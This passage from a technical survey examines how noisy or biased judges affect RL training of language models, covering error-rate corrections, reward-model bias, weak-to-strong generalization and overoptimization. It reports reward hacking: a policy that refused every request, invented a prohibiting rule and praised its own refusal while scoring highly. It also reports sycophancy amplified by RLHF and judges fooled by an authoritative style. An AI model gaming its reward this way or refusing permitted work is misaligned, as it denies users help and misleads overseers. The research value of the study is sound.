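*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan et al., 2013) deals with unequal error rates. As El Mansouri and colleagues restate its result, a learner who knows both rates can convert any loss function into one whose average on the noisy labels equals the original loss on clean labels. Minimising the converted loss leads to the same solution as clean data would, but requires more labels.

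### From labels to policy training

A policy in training keeps writing new answers and receiving new verdicts, so random errors can average out over many updates instead of over a fixed dataset. Rad and colleagues describe this process with an equation for p, the probability that the policy's answer to a given question is wrong. Under GRPO,

rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)².

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Because GRPO divides rewards by σ, J/σ is the average gap between the advantages of right and wrong answers. The factor p(1 − p) appears once because GRPO learns by comparing right and wrong answers, so it needs both in its samples, and a second time because a given change in the weights moves a probability most when that probability is near one half. Learning is therefore slow on questions that the policy almost always or almost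 never gets right. If the policy never produces a right answer, even a perfect judge has no right answer to reinforce.

Everything on the right-hand side except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of training. If J is positive, the share of wrong answers falls towards zero. If J is zero, training has no consistent direction and the policy drifts. If J is negative, wrong answers gradually replace correct ones. Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors affect how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up. They estimate that training with a judge with J = 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as training with a perfect judge to reach the same accuracy.

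The delay gets longer towards the end of training if the judge sometimes rejects right answers (false negatives). Without false negatives, the share of wrong answers eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is the number of steps, so cutting it tenfold takes about three times as many steps. With them, it falls in proportion to 1/t, and the same cut takes ten times as many. False negatives slow the decline because they keep σ large. Without them, the rewards are almost identical when nearly every answer is right, so σ is tiny and GRPO magnifies each rejection.

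To test the equation, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems. They sampled eight programs per problem, checked each with unit tests, and randomly flipped the results at chosen rates. They used no KL penalty and stopped after 1,410 updates. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on its first attempt. The table gives the results after training, averaged over five runs.

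| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The equation correctly predicts the direction of learning in every row, but the collapse in the last row is larger than it predicts. The predicted decline is less than a third as fast as the predicted gain in the row with 70% false positives. Rad and colleagues suggest a partial explanation. A failing policy may write longer answers, which the training software cuts off and scores as zero, and these extra false negatives push J further down.

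The experiment can't confirm that noise leaves the final accuracy unchanged. After 1,410 updates, the policies trained with noise were still behind the one trained without it, and Rad and colleagues take no position on where the curves would end.

The equation can explain why the two rows with J = 0.3 differ. At the start of training, 87% of the programs were wrong. The judge with only false negatives accepts none of these, so it gives out few rewards and its σ is about 0.19. The other judge accepts 70% of them, and its σ is about 0.44. The gap in advantages, J/σ, is therefore about 2.3 times as large for the judge with only false negatives. When most answers are right, false negatives instead slow learning more than false positives do.

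That reversal may explain a disagreement in the literature. In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that false negatives hurt accuracy more quickly than false positives in small Qwen2.5 models trained on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. (RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, trains models on answers that a program or an answer key can check.) Their result fits the equation if those models got most of the problems right for much of the training.

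### How much random error policies tolerate

In some experiments, random errors seemed to do little harm. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each. A program's reward was the share of tests it passed, but they sometimes inverted the results for every program in a GRPO group at once. The untrained model scored 0.487 on 90 held-out problems, and training with clean rewards raised this to 0.890, averaged over two late checkpoints. With up to 20% of groups inverted, the score stayed within one percentage point of the clean-reward result. With 30% inverted, it was about two points lower, and at 40% it fell substantially. The confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the true loss could be larger than the measured one.

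Flipping individual results lowered scores more than inverting whole groups did. At a flip rate of 10%, inverting whole groups lowered Qwen3 8B's best score from 0.900 to 0.891. Inverting all the tests of individual programs lowered it to 0.864, and flipping single tests lowered it to 0.854. A second model, GLM4 9B, showed the same pattern, although most of these settings had only one or two runs.

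The arithmetic of GRPO explains much of the difference. Inverting all the rewards in a group reverses every advantage in it. If this happens to 20% of groups, their reversed updates cancel the correct updates from another 20%, leaving 60% of the signal on average. Inverting a group in which every answer is wrong changes nothing, because the rewards are still all equal.

Random errors on individual answers can give different rewards to equally good answers. Suppose all eight answers in a group are wrong and the judge has an independent 10% chance of erring on each. The probability that it accepts at least one is 57%, and if it accepts exactly one, that answer gets an advantage of about +2.6 although it is no better than the others. If the errors are random, the resulting updates cancel out over time, but they make training noisier in the meantime. In debate training, each answer usually gets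 its own debate and verdict, so the judge's random errors would add this noise. Averaging several votes per answer, as Kenton and colleagues did, reduces the errors before they reach the policy.

Even when errors are shared by a whole group, the same error rates can affect training differently. Plesner and colleagues considered a judge who, for each group, randomly and independently decides whether to reject all the right answers and whether to accept all the wrong ones. If each has a 20% chance, 64% of groups keep their advantages, 4% have them reversed, and 32% give every answer the same reward. The average signal is again 60%, but with half the variance that full inversions produce.

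Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, tested error rates well above 20%. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and inverted the reward of every answer to a random share of the questions. On MATH-500, a standard test of competition problems, the model's accuracy started at about 5% and peaked at 75.85% with clean rewards and 72.02% with 40% of the questions inverted (J = 0.2). At 50%, where J is zero, training collapsed. The researchers inverted whole questions because they expected flips of individual answers to slow learning without much effect on the final result. Plesner and colleagues' comparison suggests that they underestimated the effect of individual flips.

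A second experiment by Lv and colleagues makes the 72% less impressive. They rewarded the model for using phrases such as "First I need to" and never checked its answers. It still reached 70.21% before its reasoning grew so long that it ran out of space to answer. Most of the improvement from 5% therefore didn't require any information about which answers were right. Apparently, Qwen2.5-7B could already solve these problems, and training mainly got it to reason in a way that used that ability. A judge with J = 0.2 may be good enough for that kind of training but still work poorly when the model has to learn something new.

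Plesner and colleagues' experiment has a similar weakness. They subtracted a fixed penalty whenever the model failed to produce a code block, and they never corrupted that penalty, so part of the gain under noise may come from learning the format.

El Mansouri and colleagues found much larger losses. They flipped the rewards of individual answers and trained with Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. These are some of the final accuracies without any correction for the noise:

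| Model and task | Clean | J = 0.7 | J = 0.3 | J = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3% | 69.4% | 62.2% | 48.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.7% | 59.8% | 50.2% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.2% | 39.5% | 24.9% | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.8% | 51.0% | 52.6% | – |

The largest drop is 30.7 points, for Llama-3.2-1B at J = 0.1. The last two rows are harder to explain. The two models had almost the same clean accuracy on the same task, but the same error rates lowered one model's accuracy by 27.4 points and the other's by 0.2.

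### Why theory and experiment part

Rad and colleagues' claim about fate applies to training that continues indefinitely, but real training stops. If a clean run levels off long before the end, a run slowed by errors has time to catch up. This may be why Lv and colleagues, whose curves had flattened within 150 steps, saw such a small gap. If the clean run is still improving when training stops, the slower run ends with lower accuracy.

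Extra computation may not recover the lost accuracy. Mitsuhashi and colleagues tested the prediction by sampling more answers per question, and the accuracy gap persisted, with sharply diminishing returns. Their test doesn't quite settle whether errors change where training ends up or only how fast it gets there, because in Rad and colleagues' equation a larger group of answers makes each update less erratic but no larger. Only more steps move the policy further. However, Rad and colleagues also expected extra samples to speed up learning, and this result counts against that.

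With a KL penalty, a noisier judge leaves the final policy closer to the starting one. The penalty's pull towards the starting policy doesn't depend on the judge, while the push from the verdicts is proportional to J, and the policy settles where the two balance. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that the final accuracy is strictly lower with noise than without it, and Rad and colleagues reach a similar conclusion when they add the penalty to their equation.

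For a method that doesn't divide rewards by their standard deviation, the best policy multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^(J/β), where β is the penalty coefficient. Suppose a policy starts at 20% right, or odds of 1 to 4. With β = 0.2, it ends at 97% with a perfect judge (J = 1), 53% with J = 0.3 and 29% with J = 0.1. With β = 0.04, it ends above 99% with either of the first two judges and at 75% with the third. Since only the ratio J/β matters, a developer could offset random errors by weakening the penalty in proportion to J. That would be unwise if some of the judge's errors follow a pattern, because the penalty also limits how far the policy can move towards exploiting them.

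Part of the loss in the table comes from the training set-up, not just from the noise. Gupta and Joshi point out that El Mansouri and colleagues trained for a fixed number of passes through the data, with a KL penalty but without GRPO's usual clipping, which limits how much one update can change an answer's probability. Restoring the clipping in a short additional experiment raised accuracy under noise by about six points.

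None of this explains why models differ so much under the same conditions. Gupta and Joshi report that in Lv and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the questions were inverted, although J was still 0.4, a value at which the theory predicts only slower learning. Lv and colleagues attribute the collapse to Llama's weaker reasoning before training.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) supports that explanation with a more direct test. The researchers corrupted the answer keys for some of the training questions. On mathematics, Llama's test performance deteriorated once half or more of the keys were wrong, yet its training reward rose almost as fast as with correct keys, which suggests that it was memorising the wrong answers. Qwen models did better on mathematics and science but showed the same pattern on graph problems,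 which are rare in pretraining data. When the researchers gave a Llama base model further pretraining on mathematics and then trained it on written-out reasoning, it learned successfully under noisy rewards too. A model's tolerance therefore seems to depend on what it learned beforehand rather than on its family. El Mansouri and colleagues' results on MATH, where Llama-3.2-3B lost little accuracy and Qwen3-4B lost half, also don't fit a simple rule about families.

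A corrupted answer key isn't random error in the sense used here, because it rewards the same wrong answer every time the question comes up. Zhu and Kang's *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), whose title seems to contradict Plesner and colleagues, also tests errors of this kind. According to Gupta and Joshi, Zhu and Kang built their wrong labels from the model's own wrong answers. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of these labels rose, and when all the labels were made this way, the model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than with clean ones. About 16% of the supposedly wrong labels turned out to be right. Plesner and colleagues instead drew new errors each time a problem came up, so no particular mistake could accumulate.

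Real judges fall between these cases. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with an AI judge that predicted whether each test would pass, Qwen3 8B's best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge but only 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, though both judges recognised more than 90% of the passes. Lv and colleagues used reward models to train a policy on open-ended questions. Training with a 75%-accurate reward model worked nearly as well as training with an 85%-accurate one, but training with a 65%-accurate one worked much worse. Neither comparison isolates random error, because a model's mistakes usually have recurring causes.

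### Correcting the reward for known error rates

If a developer knows a and b, the expected-verdict formula can be run backwards. Subtracting a from the verdict and dividing by J gives

corrected reward = (verdict − a)/J.

Suppose a judge accepts a wrong answer with probability a = 0.3 and rejects a right answer with probability b = 0.1. The corrected reward is 0.7/0.6, or about 1.17, for an acceptance and −0.3/0.6, or −0.5, for a rejection. A right answer then receives 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1 on average, and a wrong answer receives 0.3 × 1.17 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0. These averages equal the true rewards, although no single corrected reward does. This correction applies Natarajan and colleagues' method to rewards.

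Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*, call it a backward correction. They also propose a forward correction, which reweights each answer in the policy update instead of reconstructing its reward. It needs only the false-negative rate, because it is meant to recover only the direction of the clean update, not its size.

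The backward correction subtracts a constant from each reward and divides the result by a positive number. Ordinary GRPO cancels this correction because it standardises the rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also replace the standard deviation of the noisy rewards with an estimate of what it would be without noise. For Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K, with 20% false positives and 10% false negatives, accuracy was 75.7% without correction, 75.4% with the reward correction alone and 77.9% with both changes. Training on clean rewards gave 78.4%.

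Under Dr. GRPO, the reward correction works by itself, and it mostly acts like a larger step size and a relatively weaker KL penalty. It raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy at J = 0.1 from 48.4% to 56.3%, still 18 points below the clean result. The correction can't restore information that the verdicts never contained, and dividing by a small J magnifies the random errors along with the signal. Oddly, at J = 0.7, the corrected Llama-3.2-1B reached 71.0%, above the 65.7% it reached with clean rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation, but the clean run may simply have had a poorly chosen step size.

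Applying the correction to a real judge requires measuring its error rates on answers already known to be right or wrong. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of the GSM8K training problems, about 1,500, and made half of the correct solutions wrong by changing numbers. They measured a false positive rate of 2.0% and a false negative rate of 39.2% for the reward model AceMath-7B-RM. Correcting for these errors raised Llama-3.2-1B's score from 52.5% to 59.2%. On programming problems, with a reward model that accepted 53% of wrong programs, the correction improved one policy by 1.5 points and the other by 0.1.

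Estimating J takes more known answers when the judge is worse. Under El Mansouri and colleagues' bound, estimating J to within 10% of its value with 95% confidence takes about 2,400 right answers and 2,400 wrong ones if J is 0.6, but about 88,000 of each if J is 0.1, because this number also grows as 1/J². If J is close to zero, an estimate from a small sample can have the wrong sign, and the correction would then train the policy towards wrong answers.

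Developers want debate for questions whose answers they can't check, so they would have to measure the judge's error rates on easier questions and assume they carry over. The wrong answers used in the measurement also have to resemble the ones the policy will write. A correct solution with one number altered is probably easier to reject than the policy's own failed attempt at a correct solution, so a false-positive rate measured on altered solutions would probably be too low.

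## What a reward model learns from a consistently wrong judge

A reward model learns to predict the judge's verdicts, and it learns about the truth only to the extent that those verdicts follow the truth. As it trains on more verdicts, its score for an answer gets closer to the probability that this judge would accept the answer. Chance errors cancel out, but errors triggered by some property of the answer remain in the score.

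Suppose a judge accepts 90% of wrong answers written in an authoritative style and 20% of wrong answers written plainly. With 100 verdicts on each kind, a developer can measure this 70-point gap with a standard error of about 5 points. With 10,000 verdicts on each, the standard error falls to 0.5 points. The extra verdicts make the estimate more precise but don't reduce the bias.

Take the two judges with the same J of 0.6: judge R, whose errors are random, and judge S, which accepts every right answer and every authoritative one. Given unlimited verdicts, a reward model that can tell right answers from wrong ones would arrive at these scores:

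| Answers | Fitted to judge R | Fitted to judge S |
|---|---|---|
| 40 right, authoritative | 0.8 | 1 |
| 60 right, plain | 0.8 | 1 |
| 40 wrong, authoritative | 0.2 | 1 |
| 60 wrong, plain | 0.2 | 0 |

Random errors only move the scores closer together, so the model fitted to judge R still ranks every right answer above every wrong one. With a cut-off of 0.5, it would classify all 200 answers correctly, although judge R is wrong a fifth of the time. The model fitted to judge S gives the maximum score to every authoritative answer, including the 40 wrong ones, and is wrong as often as judge S.

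Developers usually test a reward model on how well it predicts verdicts held back from training. In this example, the worse model would score higher on that test, because it would predict all of judge S's new verdicts, while the better model would predict only 80% of judge R's.

A reward model that can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones makes the judge's bias worse. Judge S accepts every authoritative answer and half of the plain ones, so the model would score every authoritative answer 1 and every plain answer 0.5. A right plain answer would then score below a wrong authoritative one, though judge S would accept both.

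### Biased comparisons, biased rewards

Some verdicts pick the better of two answers instead of accepting or rejecting one. Reward models for such data usually follow the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

The difference between the fitted scores of two answers is the log-odds that judges prefer the first to the second. If judges prefer the answer that agrees with the user in 60% of comparisons, agreement raises an answer's score by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

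Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, apply this to sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's false belief. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to fit them, the learned reward favours agreement over correction exactly when the labelers' average log-odds of preferring agreement are positive. A few strong preferences can therefore outweigh many mild ones. Suppose labelers prefer agreement 60% of the time on 90% of the pairs, but prefer correction 99% of the time on the other 10%. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, but its average log-odds are about −0.09, so the learned reward slightly favours correction.

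Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreeing with a user who suggests a wrong answer to a factual question. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with the models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The test didn't compare these scores with labelers' preferences on the same questions, so it can't separate bias in the labels from bias that the models added.

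Reward models seem to add some bias of their own. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that surface features had a correlation of +0.36 with the choices of trained preference models, but −0.12 with human preferences. The paper attributes this to the models relying too heavily on patterns in the training data. A reward model trained on limited data can therefore be more biased than the people it learned from.

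A reward model can learn a bias from a judge's verdicts even when the judge was told to avoid it. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a Gemma model chose between responses under Claude's constitution, a document of principles that explicitly discourages sycophancy. The reward model fitted to Gemma's choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight.

### Why the verdicts alone can't reveal the bias

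Judge S would give the same verdicts if it were perfect and every authoritative answer happened to be right. In either case, the dataset contains 80 accepted authoritative answers, 60 accepted plain ones and 60 rejected plain ones. A developer can see that the judge always accepts answers in the authoritative style, but not whether the judge is biased or those answers are all right. More verdicts from the same judge would fit both explanations equally well. To choose between them, the developer needs outside information, such as some answers already known to be right or wrong.

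A second judge helps only with errors that the two judges don't share. If each judge's score is the truth plus that judge's error, subtracting one score from the other cancels both the truth and any error they have in common. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a version of this for a "student" model that learns by a linear rule from several weak supervisors. They construct two situations that produce the same supervisor labels. Training on the first supervisor's labels makes the student more accurate than that supervisor in one situation and less accurate in the other. Without known answers, any method for telling the situations apart will be wrong at least half the time in one of them, however much unlabelled data it has.

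Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier AI judges shared so many errors that they provided only about as much information as two independent votes. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that human raters who work under the same conditions can also shift their judgements in the same direction, and that a reward model will probably learn the shift.

Consistent labels can be inaccurate. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), five annotators guessed which of two blog posts a man had written. Their labels were perfectly consistent, but only 60% of their test-set labels were correct.

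### Can a reward model do better than its judge?

Developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model, which already contains a lot of information about which answers are right. Training on the judge's verdicts might give the reward model a rough indication of what to look for, and it could then use that information to identify right answers more reliably than the judge.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this idea at OpenAI. They used a small model to label examples and trained a much larger one on those labels. To measure success, they compared the student with its supervisor and with the same large model trained on true labels:

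gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (trained on true labels − supervisor).

If a student scores 75%, its weak supervisor 60%, and the same model trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the other two. GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on standard language tasks when a GPT-2-level model supplied the labels. Students usually recovered only about 10% on the data that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, which is the closest case to debate verdicts.

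Part of the gain came from stopping before the student had fully copied its supervisor. Burns and colleagues note that, with unlimited data, a student trained simply to fit weak labels should imitate them perfectly and recover none of the gap. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its true accuracy often rose and then began to fall during the first pass through the labels. Stopping at the best point would have recovered about 5 more percentage points of the gap in reward modelling and 15 more on the language tasks, but finding that point requires the true labels.

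The same researchers also kept the error rate fixed and varied the pattern of the errors. In one experiment, the student was a linear classifier that used a language model's internal features to answer science questions. When the supervisor was a similar classifier with access to only some of those features, the student could reproduce its mistakes and hardly improved on it. When the errors were random flips, the student became much more accurate than its labels. The researchers then randomly flipped some of the weaker classifier's labels. The student averaged away the random errors but kept the systematic ones, so it ended up about as accurate as that classifier had been before the flips.

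Language models showed a similar pattern, copying errors on the longest prompts much faster than a weak model's natural errors. Another experiment made copying trivial by adding the supervisor's label to each prompt as an opinion ("I think this is correct"). Students then recovered 0.2% of the gap, compared with about 20% on the original tasks. An extra training term that encourages the student to trust its own predictions raised recovery to about 80% on the original tasks, but to only about 5% when the label was in the prompt.

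Still, larger students agreed less with their supervisors' errors than smaller students did. One explanation is that a smaller model's mistakes are hard to imitate. Burns and colleagues warn that the result may not hold for human supervisors, because future models will probably be good at predicting what people would say.

Later research explains when students improve on their supervisors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three advantages that earlier theories attribute to the student: greater capacity, stronger regularisation (limits on how closely it can fit the labels), and early stopping. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) considers differences in the two models' knowledge. A student that starts at 60% accuracy might reach 75% with a 70%-accurate supervisor if each has knowledge the other lacks. By that reasoning,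 a reward model from the same family as the judge would have less new knowledge to add.

In Li and Cai's analysis, the student inherits the errors that it can represent and filters out the rest. In their example, two groups of supervisors each have an average squared error of 5. The student's error is 3 when it can't represent the largest part of a group's errors and 6 when it can. Any language model can represent length, tone or agreement with the user, so a reward model will easily copy errors that depend on them. It is more likely to correct errors that are scattered and hard to predict from the answer, provided it can already recognize right answers fairly well.

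A student can also fail because its supervisor learned from a different mix of examples than the one it labels. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, use the example of a classifier that recognises cows partly by the pasture behind them. If unusual pictures, such as cows in a desert, are equally common in the supervisor's training data and in the data it labels, the student always does better than the supervisor, given enough labels. If the proportions differ, the student can fail to improve on the supervisor even with unlimited labels. A debate judge is likely to face this mismatch, because a policy's answers may differ a lot from the text the judge learned from.

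A reward model's prior knowledge helps only if training picks out correctness rather than some more prominent property. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods that avoid poor supervision by using no labels or only labels from easy tasks. When the task was to identify factually correct political statements, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. None worked reliably across the tests. *Trust Functions* (2026) also describes a persistent gap between students trained on weak labels and models trained on true labels.

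### Labels that repeat the model's own mistakes

Systematic errors also harm a policy that learns from them directly, without a reward model. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, the 12,769 wrong answer keys came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model that Zhu and Kang were training, so each key rewarded a mistake the model already tended to make. The average training reward was therefore 149% higher than with correct keys, and the model's outputs became less varied. Given several attempts per problem, the trained model solved fewer problems than it had before training. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop.

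They also made half of the keys wrong and tried five modified training algorithms, including the forward correction of Cai and colleagues, for which they supplied the true error rates. None of the five beat ordinary GRPO by more than two points on every benchmark, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with correct keys.

Corrections for random noise fail here because they treat all acceptances alike. For judge S, the corrected reward is 1 for an acceptance and about −0.67 for a rejection. Wrong answers now earn zero on average, as they should, but the policy still earns 1 for any authoritative wrong answer and about −0.67 for a plain one.

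Human mistakes had similar effects. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and found and corrected errors in 372 of them. Five models were each 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the original set than on the corrected one. The correction for random noise didn't reliably help here either.

These experiments probably overstate the harm from a typical debate judge. A wrong answer key rejects the right answer, while a judge that accepts plausible mistakes may accept the right answer too. Making 10% of the keys wrong lowered accuracy on mathematics by only about 1.5 points. Using random integers as keys did more damage than using the model's own mistakes, and pushed accuracy below that of the untrained model. But those random keys contained no information about the right answers, unlike the verdicts of a judge that makes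 occasional random errors.

### Losing the debate transcript

A reward model that receives only the question and answer, not the debate, learns the average verdict on answers it does not distinguish.

A reward model can make systematic errors even if the judge makes none. Suppose a critic always points to the faulty line in a wrong solution, and the judge always checks it correctly. On some type of problem, 70% of the policy's short solutions are right, but only 30% of its long ones. A reward model that can't find the faulty line itself would score every short solution 0.7 and every long one 0.3. A wrong short solution would then score higher than a right long one.

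Leaving the transcript out of the reward model's input can also remove a bias. Suppose critics sometimes sway the judge with bold type and capitals, equally often for all kinds of answers. Nothing in the question or answer predicts these errors, so they average out like random ones. *From Constitutions to Control* makes the related point that a reward model is less able to learn a bias that depends on information it doesn't receive. A reward model that can find the faulty line itself loses little without the transcript.

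This argument is based on how developers fit reward models, not on experiments with debate. If it is right, a developer could avoid the loss by also giving the reward model the debate transcript, much as Irving and colleagues originally proposed. This would save the judge's time, but each new answer would still need its own debate.

Another option is to run an AI judge on every answer instead of training a reward model, as Kenton and colleagues did. Each verdict then depends on objections to that particular answer, and no reward model adds further errors. However, the judge still makes the same systematic errors every time.

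### Judges that copy another judge

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest experimental evidence on what is lost when a model is trained to copy a judge. The study, done at Meta, used open-ended requests with no checkable answer and didn't involve debate. A large model, gpt-oss-120b, acted as the "gold" judge, reasoning about each response and then scoring it from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to copy it, using about 164,000 scored responses.

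Some of the small judges learned to give only a score, much like an ordinary reward model. Others learned to reproduce the gold judge's reasoning before giving a score, and were then trained with reinforcement learning to match its scores. The researchers used the small judges to train three policies with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, scoring every answer with the judge. The table shows how well some of the small judges agreed with the gold judge on a fixed set of responses, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

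| Small judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold judge's view of the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 0.878 | Scores rose, then fell |
| 14B, score only, with the gold judge's grading criteria | 0.897 | Similar failure |
| 8B, reasoning, but never shown the gold judge's reasoning | 0.860 | Similar failure |
| 4B, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 0.859 | High scores |
| 8B, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 0.893 | High scores |

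In the failures, the small judge's scores kept rising while the gold judge's did not. Larger score-only judges delayed this, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it. Agreement on the fixed set predicted the outcome poorly, since the 14B judge with grading criteria had the highest agreement in the table and still failed.

Access to the gold judge's reasoning made the difference. The 8B judge that never saw this reasoning also thought before scoring, so thinking alone wasn't enough. This gives some support to the argument about transcripts, because the small judges learned something from verdicts with reasons that they didn't learn from verdicts alone. The comparison is indirect, though, because the successful judges wrote their own reasoning about each new answer, whereas a reward model with a transcript would be given the debaters' arguments.

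The policies earned high scores without becoming more helpful. In all 100 outputs that the researchers inspected from a Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge, the policy refused the request, invented a rule prohibiting it, and added a note praising the refusal. The gold judge still gave high scores after the researchers changed its instructions to target this trick. On a separate creative-writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, this policy's answers beat those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. The 4B judge had probably copied the gold judge closely enough to share its weakness, so a policy that learned to fool the 4B judge could also fool the gold judge.

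## How policy training amplifies a systematic error

If a judge rewards a certain mistake slightly more than a right answer, a policy that starts out making the mistake once in a thousand answers can end up making it almost every time. Training multiplies probabilities, so a small difference in reward can become a large difference in how often an answer appears.

Suppose developers train a policy to maximise its average reward minus β times its KL divergence from the starting policy. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, give the best possible policy for this objective:

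final probability = starting probability × e^(reward/β) / Z.

Z makes the probabilities of all answers to a question add up to 1. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026), which analyses training on a language model's judgements, calls this distribution an exponential tilt of the starting model. Since Z is the same for every answer, training multiplies the ratio between two answers' probabilities by e^(difference in reward/β). With β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.6 multiplies the ratio by about 400. If two answers have the same reward, their ratio doesn't change, however weak the penalty.

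Suppose a judge accepts 80% of right answers, 20% of ordinary wrong answers, and every answer that uses a certain trick. Before training, half of the policy's answers are right, and one in 1,000 is a wrong answer that uses the trick. Answers that use the trick earn 0.2 more reward than right answers do on average. After training with β = 0.1, about 1.5% of answers use the trick. That share is 23% with β = 0.04 and 98% with β = 0.02.

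### Judges R and S after training

Judge R's random errors give right answers an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.2, while judge S gives 1 to every right or authoritative answer and 0 to the rest. With the same starting answers as before, half of them right and 40% authoritative, the formula gives these results:

| β | Right answers, judge R | Right answers, judge S | Wrong answers that judge S accepts | J of judge S |
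|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 50% | 40% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 65% | 62% | 64% | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 77% | 68% | 83% | 0.17 |
| 0.2 | 95% | 71% | 99% | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 71% | over 99.9% | 0.00 |

With judge R, accuracy approaches 100% as the penalty weakens. With judge S, it stops at 71%. Right answers make up 50% of the starting answers and authoritative wrong ones 20%. Judge S gives both a reward of 1, so their ratio stays at 5 to 2. Training removes only the plain wrong answers, so 0.5/0.7, or 71%, of the remaining answers are right.

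A developer watching the reward would see acceptance rise from 70% to 100%. Judge S's J falls to zero, although the judge never changes, because training has removed all the wrong answers the judge could recognise.

The KL penalty offers little protection here. Moving the policy to the answers that judge S accepts requires a KL divergence of 0.36 (the natural logarithm of 1/0.7). Moving it to right answers only, as training with judge R nearly does, requires 0.69. A penalty strong enough to prevent the first change would also prevent the second.

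The 71% figure also depends on the policy getting every question right half the time. If it is right 5% of the time on half of the questions and 95% of the time on the rest, its average accuracy still starts at 50%. Training with judge S then raises accuracy to 12% on the hard questions and 98% on the easy ones, an average of only 55%. The harm is greatest on hard questions, where authoritative wrong answers outnumber right ones.

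### If style is easier to learn than correctness

These figures describe the best policy for the objective, but training may not find it. A language model uses the same parameters for every answer, so an update that makes one authoritative answer more probable also makes an authoritative style more probable on other questions. But making one right answer more probable may do little to help the model answer a question that needs a different calculation.

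If the policy learns to write everything in the authoritative style before it gets better at the task, Judge S accepts every answer, all advantages are zero, and learning stops at 50% accuracy instead of 71%. This policy's KL divergence from the starting policy is 0.92, higher than the optimum's, but training could still reach it first. If the style also makes mistakes more likely, accuracy can end up below 50%.

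*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) provides some evidence that models learn simple features more readily. Smaller models and models held closer to their starting point relied more on features such as length.

### How the true reward can rise and then fall

In the optimum for judge S, the true reward stops rising but doesn't fall, because no wrong answer earns more than a right one. Overoptimization requires a bad answer with a higher reward than a good one. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with three possible outputs:

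| Output | Starting probability | True quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

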